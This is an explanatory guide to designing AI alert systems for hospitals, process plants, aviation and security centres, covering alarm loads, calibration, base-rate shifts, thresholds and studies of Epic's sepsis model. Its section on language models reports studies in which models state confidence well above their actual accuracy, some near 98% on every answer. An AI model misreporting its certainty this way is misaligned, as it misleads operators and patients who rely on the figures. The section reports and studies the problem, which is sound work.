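Several nurses described similar experiences with AI alerts in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026). UC Davis Health tried a chest sensor called BioButton on a bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there and a union representative, said its alerts reported changes in vital signs without specifics, and that she often found nothing when she followed up. She said the nurses noticed trouble in the sickest patients much faster than the device did. The hospital dropped it after about a year because its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Some of these alerts may have been false and others late, and a count of overrides would not have separated the two.

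Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, estimated that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. This is one nurse's impression, and a PPV of 0.5 would be high compared with that of the invented sepsis model. Mitchell's complaint was partly that staff must assess the patient after each alert, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser said that it tests its tools rigorously and monitors them continuously. A duty to respond, like the one Manzey and colleagues recommend for some alarms, prevents the cry-wolf effect, but it means that every alert, true or false, interrupts staff's other work.

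Such a duty can also produce the opposite error. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, was receiving an elderly woman with very low blood pressure when the system flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart refused because he had seen a dialysis catheter, and her failing kidneys might not cope with the extra fluid. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. If staff must respond to an alert, the required response should be to examine the patient, not to give a treatment that could harm some patients.

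The timing of an alert also matters. *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute (Wells and Park, 2026), describes a fictional nurse whose day is assembled from real nurses' experiences. She is checking on one patient when a remote "virtual nurse" sends her to another who might fall. In an interview with Hagland (2026), *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise is hopeful about sepsis models that combine small changes over several hours. But he wants triage nurses to help design such tools because they know what happens when an alert arrives in the middle of an assessment.

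These accounts come from a few people, some of them active in staffing disputes, so they cannot show how common the problems are.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2 give benchmarks for the alarm load on each operator in a process plant. An average of about one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, or roughly 150 a day, is very likely to be acceptable. About two every ten minutes, or 300 a day, is the most an operator can be expected to manage. Ten or more within ten minutes count as an alarm flood, and ISA-18.2 suggests keeping floods to less than about 1% of the time.

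These numbers come from industrial experience, not from experiments that raised the alarm rate until operators began to fail. EEMUA developed its figures in the 1990s, drawing partly on a survey of British chemical plants and power stations for HSE. ISA's figures follow EEMUA's, and the IEC adapted its standard from ISA's, so the agreement between the documents is not independent confirmation.

The benchmarks also count every alarm equally. If an average alarm takes five minutes to diagnose and resolve, two every ten minutes will occupy the operator completely. If it takes 30 seconds, the same rate uses a tenth of their time. The benchmarks can still help identify an overloaded plant, since 2,000 alarms a day per operator is clearly a problem, but they can't show that a plant with 140 is safe.

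### An alert budget for a new AI source

A team can set an alarm limit for a new AI source by taking a benchmark alarm rate and subtracting the alarms that operators already get. In an invented example, a site accepts six alarms an hour for each operator, or 72 in a 12-hour shift, and the existing system averages 60. The AI source may then add at most 12 alarms per shift, including both true and false ones.

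A model that scores one operator's 200 pumps once a minute produces 144,000 scores in 12 hours. If healthy pumps cross the alarm threshold in 0.1% of cases, that makes 144 false crossings, twice the operator's limit of 72 alarms from all sources. Many of these will be the same pump crossing minute after minute. If each episode lasts ten minutes and raises only one alarm, the number falls to about 14. That is still too many, even before counting true alarms, because the 60 existing alarms leave room for only 12. The team could raise the threshold, which would miss more failures, or send the less urgent predictions to the maintenance planner. It could also remove existing alarms. If a single faulty level switch causes 15 of the 60, repairing it would free more room than the AI alarms require.

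The average rate is only the first thing to check:

- **Time.** If a conventional alarm takes two minutes to handle and an AI warning takes eight, because the operator must first work out where to look, then 60 of the former and 12 of the latter take 216 minutes, or 30% of the shift. The AI source supplies a sixth of the alarms and nearly half of the work.
- **Peaks.** The disturbance that sets off ordinary alarms is likely to raise the model's scores as well. If the worst ten minutes in the plant's records contain eight alarms, two AI warnings at the same moment will make a flood.
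- **PPV.** Twelve alarms per shift would fit the budget even if only one in 36 were true. But a PPV of 3% is far below the lowest level in the experiments, and unless checking is quick, operators will probably stop responding.

Hospitals have no equally familiar benchmark for AI alerts, and Ray and colleagues leave it to future research to find the level at which fatigue sets in. A ward can still calculate how many hours of work the alerts create. With the invented sepsis model, 10,000 patients produce 575 alerts. If a nurse needs 15 minutes to assess each one, that is about 144 hours of nursing, or 1.8 hours for every true case the model detects. Managers have to decide whether finding those cases earlier is worth the time and, if they don't add staff, which other patients will get less attention.

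## Checking that a confidence score can be believed

An operator may take several months to learn that only one sepsis warning in seven is true. A confidence score could show this from the first day and also separate the warnings that are probably right from those that are probably wrong. But the score helps only if it matches actual outcomes, so a team has to find out what it represents and compare it with those outcomes.

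### What the number may stand for

Many AI warnings come from a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories such as "dip" and "no dip". Its last step produces a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability but may not match how often the predicted outcome occurs. Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, give the example of a model that forecasts rain with 90% confidence when it rains on only 70% of such days.

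A score may also be the share of models that agree, so a product may report 80% when eight of ten models forecast a steam pressure dip. But models that learned from the same records can all be wrong about a situation missing from those records. Even models from different companies make some of the same mistakes. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, put 41 document-search questions to models from six companies and found that their errors were positively correlated. The average correlation was 0.43 under the original marking and 0.21 after provisional corrections to the marking, so its size is uncertain.

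Some systems instead give a prediction set, a list of possible answers such as "blocked filter or stuck valve". A conformal procedure uses past cases with known outcomes to calculate how long the list must be to contain the right answer in, say, 90% of cases. The 90% is the procedure's success rate over many cases, and it holds only if new cases resemble the past ones.

A language model can state its certainty in words or as a percentage, but that statement is also generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that such a model has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right. The model also assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. These probabilities are different from the certainty it states, and many commercial services do not reveal them.

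### Comparing scores with outcomes

The basic test is a reliability diagram. The team sorts past cases into bands by score and plots one point per band, with the band's mean score on the horizontal axis and the share of its cases that proved true on the vertical axis. If the system is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence.

Suppose a system raised 200 alerts with scores near 90%, and 120 of them (60%) were true. The point would lie 30 percentage points below the diagonal, and chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large in 200 alerts. Three true alerts out of five would be much weaker evidence of miscalibration, because even if the 90% scores were perfectly calibrated, three or fewer of five alerts would be true about one time in 12.

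Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps, with more weight on the fuller bands:

ECE = sum over all bands of (cases in band ÷ all cases) × |share true − mean score|

The table puts the 200 alerts among 800 lower-scored cases from the same invented system.

| Mean score in band | Cases | Proved true | Share true | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
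| 10% | 500 | 40 | 8% | 2 |
| 30% | 200 | 50 | 25% | 5 |
| 70% | 100 | 55 | 55% | 15 |
| 90% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 30 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 + 0.2 × 30 = 9.5 points. If the supplier adds 9,000 cases that the model correctly scored near zero, the ECE falls to about one point, although 80 of the 200 alerts are still false. A purchaser should therefore ask for the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy among the cases that would raise an alert.

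Another weakness of ECE is that it measures the size of the errors but not their direction. The result also depends on where the team draws the bands, because overconfidence and underconfidence within one band cancel out. The Brier score, which needs no bands, is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the danger was real and 0 if not, so lower is better. The 200 alerts have a Brier score of 0.33, but it would have been 0.24 if the system had given every alert a confidence score of 60%.

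A score can be well calibrated without being useful. A model that gives every patient a 1% risk of sepsis, on wards where 1% develop it, has an ECE of zero but does not help the nurse decide whom to examine. The team also needs to measure ranking, usually with the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

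The same diagram works for shares of votes and for a language model's stated percentages. For prediction sets, the team counts how many contain the right answer, separately for common and rare faults. If the sets contain the right answer for 846 of 900 common faults and 54 of 100 rare ones, the overall figure is 90%, but the sets miss nearly half of the rare faults. The size of the sets also matters, because a set that lists every possible fault will always contain the right answer.

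All these tests need outcomes that operators have not changed, because a successful response can make a true warning look false in the records. The cleanest data come from shadow mode, in which the system runs on live data and records its alerts without showing them to operators.

### Correcting the scores

The standard corrections leave the model alone and convert its scores into better ones, using a separate set of cases with known outcomes. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by a single number, the temperature *t*, before the last step turns them into probabilities. With two possible outcomes, this is the same as:

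corrected odds = (original odds)^(1/*t*), where odds = probability ÷ (1 − probability)

A 90% score has odds of 9. With *t* = 2, the corrected odds are 3 and the new score is 75%. Temperature scaling needs little data because it fits only one number, and it never changes the order of the scores in a two-outcome system. But it pulls high and low scores towards 50% equally. Lowering the 90% band in the table to 60% would require a *t* of about 5.4, which would also raise the 10% band to 40%, although only 8% of the cases in that band were true.

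Isotonic regression can handle this case. It fits any curve or staircase that never falls as the score rises, so it could map the four bands to 8%, 25%, 55% and 60%. This flexibility makes it prone to overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in a small sample. Nizri and colleagues used it to cut the ECE of their rain forecasts from 8.9 points to 0.8, while accuracy stayed at about 80%. They had more than 145,000 daily weather records and set aside a tenth for validation. A refinery with 30 recorded pressure dips cannot expect to fit a detailed curve as reliably.

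Neither method adds information. If a model gives nearly the same score to true and false alerts, the best correction can only replace that score with the share of all alerts that are true.

### When the danger becomes rarer or more common

A correction made at one site can fail at the next because the base rate is different. Suppose a sepsis model is well calibrated in a hospital where 10% of monitored patients develop sepsis, and a second hospital, where the figure is 2%, installs it. If septic patients look the same to the model in both places, and so do the others, the team can correct each score with odds:

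new odds = score odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

For a score of 50%:

- The score odds are 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1.
- The old base-rate odds are 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.111.
- The new base-rate odds are 0.02 ÷ 0.98 = 0.0204.
- The new odds are 1 × 0.0204 ÷ 0.111 = 0.184.
- The corrected probability is 0.184 ÷ 1.184 = 15.5%.

If a nurse at the second hospital reads "50%", the patient's actual risk is therefore less than one in six. A score of 90% would mean a risk of 62%. If the model were instead moved from a hospital with a 2% base rate to one with a 10% base rate, a score of 50% would mean a risk of about 84%, and nurses could wait too long to examine the patient.

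Developers can cause the same error during training. Because dangerous cases are rare, developers sometimes train a model on equal numbers of dangerous and harmless cases, which makes the base rate 50%. Without a correction, a 90% score from such a model would mean about an 8% chance of sepsis on wards where 1% of patients develop it.

The odds calculation fails when more than the base rate has changed. If the second hospital's patients are older, or its laboratory returns blood results four hours later, the same readings may be stronger or weaker evidence than before. Only a new reliability diagram from that hospital can show what the scores mean there. The base rate can also change at a single site, for example when infections rise in winter, so one check at installation is not enough.

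### How well language models state their own certainty

Studies from 2026 find that language models can usually rank their answers usefully by confidence, but the percentages they state are often too high. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time.

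In one test, the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. They guessed the age at which a person would die and stated the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. For a guess within one year, they gave 34% on average, but the true figure from US life tables was about 10%. For a guess within 20 years, they gave 81%, and the true figure was 92%. An operator is most likely to want help with a rare or confusing fault, which is where such a model would probably overstate its confidence most. For the five models designed to reason before answering, stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the other six.

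The reliability of confidence scores varies widely between products. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.188 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. Five models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models.

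A plant or hospital might choose a small model so that it can run it on its own computers, but small models' confidence scores are especially unreliable. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), small models' stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy on a hard ten-choice test. Some replies contained no confidence figure that software could extract, so an interface needs a way to show that there is no score.

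Large models can be overconfident too. In the document searches by Sánchez, who works for the company Toryx, GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence was about 98% for nearly every answer, but only about 82% of its answers were right. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence was much closer to its accuracy. In its top confidence band, it averaged 94.5% confidence and 94.8% accuracy when it had only the relevant documents. When it had to find them among others, the figures were 93.5% and 88.9%. The automatic marking rejected some correct answers because of their wording, so the true gaps may be smaller. GPT-5.6-sol's scores would be hard to correct in any case, because they barely vary.

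A large model was much more overconfident on a very difficult task. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chance of settling open problems in geometry. Over 87 valid problems, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved nine (10.3%). Its estimates still helped to separate the problems it solved from those it didn't, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. Scores like these could help to order a worklist, but they should not be shown to an operator as percentages. Part of the gap between the estimates and the results may come from selection, since the model had picked problems that it rated at 50% or more, and picking by high score tends to collect overestimates. An alert threshold also picks by high score, so it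 can have the same effect.

Researchers disagree about whether token probabilities are a better source of confidence scores than the model's own stated confidence. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) argues that they have a theoretical advantage because they do not depend on the model describing its own uncertainty. But Michael and colleagues found that the two were about equally well calibrated for GPT-4o and two Llama models, and that stated confidence was often slightly better. Once a model has written "the answer should be C" in its reasoning, the token probability of the next "C" is close to 1, however weak the reasoning was.

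The model's internal activity may be a more promising source of confidence scores. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this activity contained well-calibrated information about accuracy, which was almost unrelated to the confidence the models stated. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal information reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. This requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital that rents a commercial service does not have. The hospital can still record stated scores and outcomes, and use that record to correct the scores.

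### Whether calibration changes what people do

Nizri and colleagues tested whether people act differently when a model's scores are calibrated. They recruited 325 people in the United States through an online work platform. In one task, 150 people saw the forecast chance of rain on 20 days and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played bank loan officers and could revise each decision after seeing the model's estimate of the chance that the borrower would repay. After each decision they saw the actual outcome.

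Different groups saw raw scores, scores corrected by isotonic regression, or scores with a further adjustment based on prospect theory. According to this theory of how people judge risks, they treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If people treat a stated 90% as 80%, the adjusted display shows 90% when the real figure is 80%.

With calibration alone, people's decisions followed the scores about as closely as they followed the raw ones, slightly more for rain and slightly less for loans. Decisions followed the model most closely when it had both calibration and the adjustment. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between any of these versions, so asking operators whether they trust a display is a poor way to find out how they use it.

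The result does not justify showing operators exaggerated numbers. The experiment measured how closely people followed the model, not how often they decided well, and following the model more closely is harmful when the model is wrong. The participants were also members of the public with little at stake. Trained operators who see the same system every day may notice that its "90%" warnings are correct only 80% of the time, and discount every score. Calibration is still necessary, because without it neither the operator nor the team choosing a threshold knows what the number means, but it may not improve operators' decisions.

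### When the score cannot be trusted

If the ranking is sound but the percentages are wrong or untested, the interface should show the warning without the number. This may apply to a newly installed model until the site has collected enough outcomes to check the percentages.

A confidence score can also mislead when conditions lie outside those the model was built for. Suppose a steam forecast is based only on records from periods when both of a plant's boilers were running, and one is now shut down for repair. The model will still produce a score, which may be high. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* cites evidence that language models become worse at assessing themselves when conditions shift, so operators cannot rely on a low score to reveal unfamiliar conditions. Separate software should check whether the inputs, individually and in combination, fall within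 the range the designers tested.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, addresses this situation in two objectives in Issue 02 (2024) of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper is early guidance, not a binding rule. Under EXP-18, training and instructions should include procedures for handling the results of monitoring whether the system is within the conditions it was designed for and whether confidence in its output is at the expected level. Under EXP-19, users should receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time "to take appropriate corrective action". A small amber "low confidence" symbol would not be enough, since the user needs to know what is wrong and what to do instead.

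Another objective in Issue 02, HF-06, concerns AI that works jointly with a crew. Such a system should be able to tell whether it is not functioning, is giving inappropriate output, or is relying on unreliable information. The distinction is useful for simpler systems too, because each fault needs a different response. For the steam forecast, the messages and procedures might be:

| Condition | Message | Operator's procedure |
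|---|---|---|
| Too few local outcomes to test the score | Pressure dip forecast, with no percentage | Check the steam trend before shedding equipment |
| One boiler shut down | Forecast outside tested conditions: one boiler running | Watch the pressure directly; do not rely on the forecast |
| Pressure sensor stuck | Forecast unreliable: pressure sensor fault | Use the second gauge and call a technician |
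| Server stopped | Steam forecast unavailable since 14:05 | Return to the checks used before the forecast was installed |

Without the last message, operators couldn't tell from the screen whether the server had stopped or there was nothing to warn about. The message should stay visible until the function returns. It should also interrupt the operator if they need to resume manual checks before they would otherwise notice it. A warning already on the screen when the server stops should stay there, marked with the time of its last update, because removing it would suggest that the danger had passed.

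These checks cannot catch every failure. When the base rate falls from 10% to 2%, every individual patient may still resemble those in the training data, and the only way to detect that the scores are now too high is to compare them with outcomes. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect and manage data drift and declining performance after deployment.

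EASA is revising its guidance. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June, with comments open until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. EXP-19 as worded in Issue 02 depends on a user who can take corrective action, so a system that runs with nobody present would need another safeguard, such as switching automatically to a safe state. A separate EASA proposal, NPA 2025-07, would introduce detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. Until the final texts appear, a design team should cite EXP-18 and EXP-19 as objectives of Issue 02 and compare their wording with the latest issue before seeking approval.

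## Setting the threshold at which the system speaks

A calibrated score shows how likely a danger is, but the team still has to set the threshold at which the system alerts someone. A lower threshold catches more dangerous cases but also produces more false alerts. Moving the threshold does not make the model any better at distinguishing dangerous cases from harmless ones.

### Working out the PPV in advance

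Suppliers often describe a threshold by two percentages. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases for which the system raises an alert, and specificity is the share of harmless cases for which it stays silent. A team that also knows its own base rate can calculate how many alerts will be true:

true alerts = all cases × base rate × sensitivity

false alerts = all cases × (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)

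The PPV is the true alerts divided by both kinds together. The number of cases cancels out, which leaves:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose a hospital monitors 500 ward patients a day, and 10 of them (2%) deteriorate. A nurse needs 15 minutes to assess a patient after an alert. The team is choosing between two thresholds for the same model. All the figures are invented.

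| Per day | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 98% |
| True alerts | 8 | 6 |
| False alerts | 49 | about 10 |
| All alerts | 57 | about 16 |
| PPV | 14% | 38% |
| Misses | 2 | 4 |
| Nursing time | 14 hours | 4 hours |

The lower threshold finds two more patients a day and takes ten more hours of nursing, or about five hours for each extra patient. Its PPV of 14% overstates the benefit of lowering the threshold, because the higher threshold would have found six of the eight patients anyway. Only two of the 41 extra alerts are true, a PPV of just under 5%. A team comparing two thresholds should look at the alerts that only the lower one would raise.

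### A threshold based on the costs of errors

Whether two more patients are worth ten hours depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alert. The cost comparison for answering an alert also applies to raising one. If a false alert costs C_false and a miss costs C_miss, alerting for a patient with a probability *p* of deteriorating has the lower expected cost when:

*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false

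The two sides are equal at the cost-based threshold:

*p** = C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alert, the threshold *p** is 1 ÷ 21, or about 4.8%. A threshold of 50% would be right only if the two errors were equally bad.

If a missed case is as bad as 20 false alerts, the hospital's two thresholds do almost equal harm. Counting a false alert as one unit of harm, the total is 49 + 2 × 20 = 89 units a day at the lower threshold and 9.8 + 4 × 20 = 89.8 at the higher one. A threshold between them would probably do less harm than either. The 41 patients flagged only at the lower threshold have an average risk of 4.9%, so some are probably above the break-even risk of 4.8% and worth an alert, while others are below it.

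The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The scores are calibrated. If a patient scored at 4.8% really has a 1% risk, an alert at the threshold is false 99 times in 100.
- C_miss is the harm that an alert would prevent, which may be less than the whole harm of the event. If early treatment prevents only half of it, the ratio falls from 20 to 10 and *p** rises to about 9%.
- The costs are the same for every patient, and the team can express them in one unit. A team that cannot agree on 20 can try 10 and 40, which give thresholds of 9.1% and 2.4%, and compare the number of alerts.
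- Staff answer every alert, and a false one does not affect how they treat the next.

The last assumption is the least realistic. An alert issued at a probability of exactly 4.8% is false 20 times in 21, and people in experiments answered alerts more slowly or less often even when a much larger share of them were true.

### When staff cannot answer every alert

Suppose the hospital has six hours of nursing time a day for these assessments, enough for 24 alerts. The lower threshold raises 57 alerts. If they all look alike and nurses answer 24 at random, they will find an average of 8 × 24 ÷ 57 = 3.4 of the deteriorating patients. With the higher threshold, they can answer all 16 alerts and find six. To find six with the lower threshold, they would have to answer about three-quarters of its alerts, which would take almost 11 hours.

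A team therefore also needs to find the lowest threshold at which the number of alerts fits the alert budget, and should use the higher of the two thresholds. If the budget sets the threshold, the patients who score between the two are those the hospital should check, by its own estimate of costs, but doesn't have the staff to check. Managers can use the number of these patients to argue for another nurse, or the team can put them on a worklist in order of score.

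A laboratory experiment supports accepting some false alerts. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, student pilots did a tracking task resembling flight control while an alerting system helped them watch for traffic conflicts. As the system became more prone to false alerts, the pilots complied with it less but did better at the tracking task. The experimenters concluded that systems prone to misses hurt performance and that a ratio of four false alerts per miss was justified. The hospital's lower threshold produces about 25 false alerts per miss and its higher one about 2.5. But four to one can't be a general target, because with the same sensitivity and specificity the ratio rises as the danger becomes rarer.

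### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-documented case of a troublesome threshold is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of this version on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts for 18% of patients, with a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%. Of the 6,971 patients with alerts, 183, or about one in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* also reports the team's finding that staff who reassessed patients every time the score passed 6 would need to evaluate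 109 to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours.

Epic replied that the researchers had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false alerts. It also cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that associated the model with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. That study addresses whether patients fare better, which sensitivity and PPV do not measure. The point about the threshold is weaker, because a higher threshold would have reduced the false alerts but caused the model, which was already missing two-thirds of the sepsis cases, to miss even more.

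Epic also recommended a threshold of six, according to Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. They studied 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston during 2023, of which 4.9% produced an alert. When they counted only sepsis that began within six hours of the alert, the sensitivity was 14.7% and the PPV 7.6%. When they counted sepsis at any point in the hospital stay, the PPV rose to 31.4%, but in half of the cases counted as successes the alert came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

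Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. For each system they found the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

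| Health system | Base rate | Threshold score | Specificity | PPV | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% | 4.2 hours |

The second version is clearly better than the first, which had a PPV of only 7% to 14% in these systems at the same sensitivity. But a threshold that works in one hospital may fail in another, even though all four systems had tuned the model before using it. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and if Emory used Michigan's threshold of 14, it would get many more alerts.

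MetroHealth also had a higher PPV than Michigan, despite having less than half the base rate, because the model's specificity was much higher there. Under the PPV formula, more sepsis means a higher PPV if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they often don't. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes earlier research in which Epic's model did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

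The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. The second version gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded people who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means warning in advance of about 42% of all cases.

Hospitals can get very different PPVs from the same model depending on whether they count patients or scores. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the untuned second version in shadow mode at three hospitals around Boston, using the threshold of 25 that Epic suggests for a first evaluation. When they counted each hospital stay once, the PPV was 14.5%, or six false alerts for each true one. When they checked every hour whether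 a recent high score preceded sepsis within eight hours, the PPV was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The second figure is closer to what nurses would see if the system repeated its alerts.

An obvious remedy is to silence a patient's alerts for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence and found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts but left the PPV low. The same silence had a more serious drawback in a study by Tuttle and colleagues, where the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that early false alerts had silenced later ones that would have come close to the onset of sepsis. A hospital that uses such a silence could let alerts resume early if the score rises well above the level staff have already reviewed.

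Epic now agrees with its critics about local validation. In a response quoted by Vaidya, a healthcare journalist, the company said that a recent meta-analysis of its prediction tools mostly covered first-generation models, and that the analysis's finding on the value of local validation matched the advice Epic gives customers. Neither of the 2026 studies of the second version measured whether its alerts save lives.

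### A simulated test in a security centre

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, applied the cost-based threshold to computer security, where an analyst must either escalate an alert or close it. They assumed that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alert, which gives a threshold of 9.1%. They then trained two kinds of model on a public collection of labelled network traffic and compared three rules for escalating:

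| Escalate when | Missed attacks, logistic regression | False alerts, logistic regression | Missed attacks, random forest | False alerts, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score is at least 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Raw score is at least 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Calibrated score is at least 9.1% | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

Compared with the 50% rule, the cost-based rule cut the total cost by a factor of about six for logistic regression and 15 for the random forest. Most of this reduction follows from the scoring, which counts each missed attack ten times and so favors a rule that escalates far more readily and misses fewer attacks. The comparison also changes the calibration and the threshold together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

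No analysts took part in the evaluation. The 70% rule represents analysts who are assumed to trust raw scores too much and escalate only when the number looks high. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a study with 25 students and 15 security practitioners but leave it to future work. For now, the results show what would happen if analysts always followed the system's recommendation. At ten minutes each, the random forest's 18,007 false alerts would take about 3,000 hours to investigate, and analysts faced with that workload might well stop following the recommendations.

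The framework also includes a safety rule that has no effect. It escalates any alert with a calibrated score between 45% and 55%, even if the score is below the threshold, on the grounds that the model is unsure. But the threshold is 9.1%, so these alerts are escalated anyway. With a cost-based threshold this low, the doubtful cases are those with scores close to it, not near 50%.

### Waiting for the condition to persist

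A system can also hold back an alert until the score has stayed above the threshold for a set time. This prevents alerts caused by brief disturbances, such as a sensor slipping when a patient turns over in bed. The delay helps less when the false score has a lasting cause. If a wrong laboratory result raises a sepsis score, the score will stay high until the next result arrives, so the delay only postpones the false alert.

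Requiring a high score to persist before the system alerts shortens the warning. If a model scores patients every 15 minutes and the system requires three high scores in a row, each alert comes 30 minutes after the first high score. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a quarter of the true alerts at Emory came 42 minutes or less before sepsis. A 30-minute delay would leave those patients with at most 12 minutes of warning, and some of their alerts would come too late.

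The longest a system can wait before alerting operators is the shortest likely warning time minus the time they need to notice the problem, diagnose it and act. For example, a steam pressure forecast that gives at least ten minutes' notice can wait up to three minutes if operators need three minutes to notice and diagnose the problem and four to shed equipment (both invented figures). If requiring the forecast to persist for three minutes does not remove enough false alerts, the team needs a different remedy, because a longer wait would leave operators too little time to act on some correct forecasts.

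Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin cite research in which a small delay improved operators' performance with lower-priority, less reliable signals. This supports delaying a doubtful maintenance forecast, but not a collision alert.

### Requiring a second source

Another option is to alert only when a second, separate source agrees. Suppose the hospital keeps its lower threshold and adds a check that confirms 90% of the patients who are deteriorating and wrongly confirms 20% of the others. If the model and the check make their errors independently:

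- Sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, so the system finds 7.2 patients a day.
- The false-alert rate is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, which gives 9.8 false alerts a day.
- The PPV is 7.2 ÷ 17 = 42%.

Raising the threshold gave almost the same number of alerts but found only six patients. The second source does better because it adds information. The gain will be smaller if both sources rely on the same blood test, since a wrong result would affect both. The team must also decide what happens when the second source is unavailable. If the system alerts only with confirmation, one broken sensor can block every alert.

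In air traffic control, for example, *Guidance Material for Short Term Conflict Alert*, from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, lists alert confirmation as a separate stage after conflict detection. The basic system predicts from radar tracks, so it may raise an alert for a climbing aircraft that is about to level off safely below another. EUROCONTROL's *Model-based performance evaluation of STCA operations* (2010) found fewer of these unnecessary alerts when the system also used the altitude the controller had cleared or the pilot had selected, combined with less conservative settings for separation and warning time.

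The same data can also reveal a danger sooner. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European partnership for modernising air traffic management, describes a system that reads the altitude selected in the cockpit before the aircraft starts to climb or descend. It can therefore detect a misheard instruction in time to correct the error. A rule that used these data only to confirm radar conflicts would lose this benefit.

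### Delaying until certainty rises

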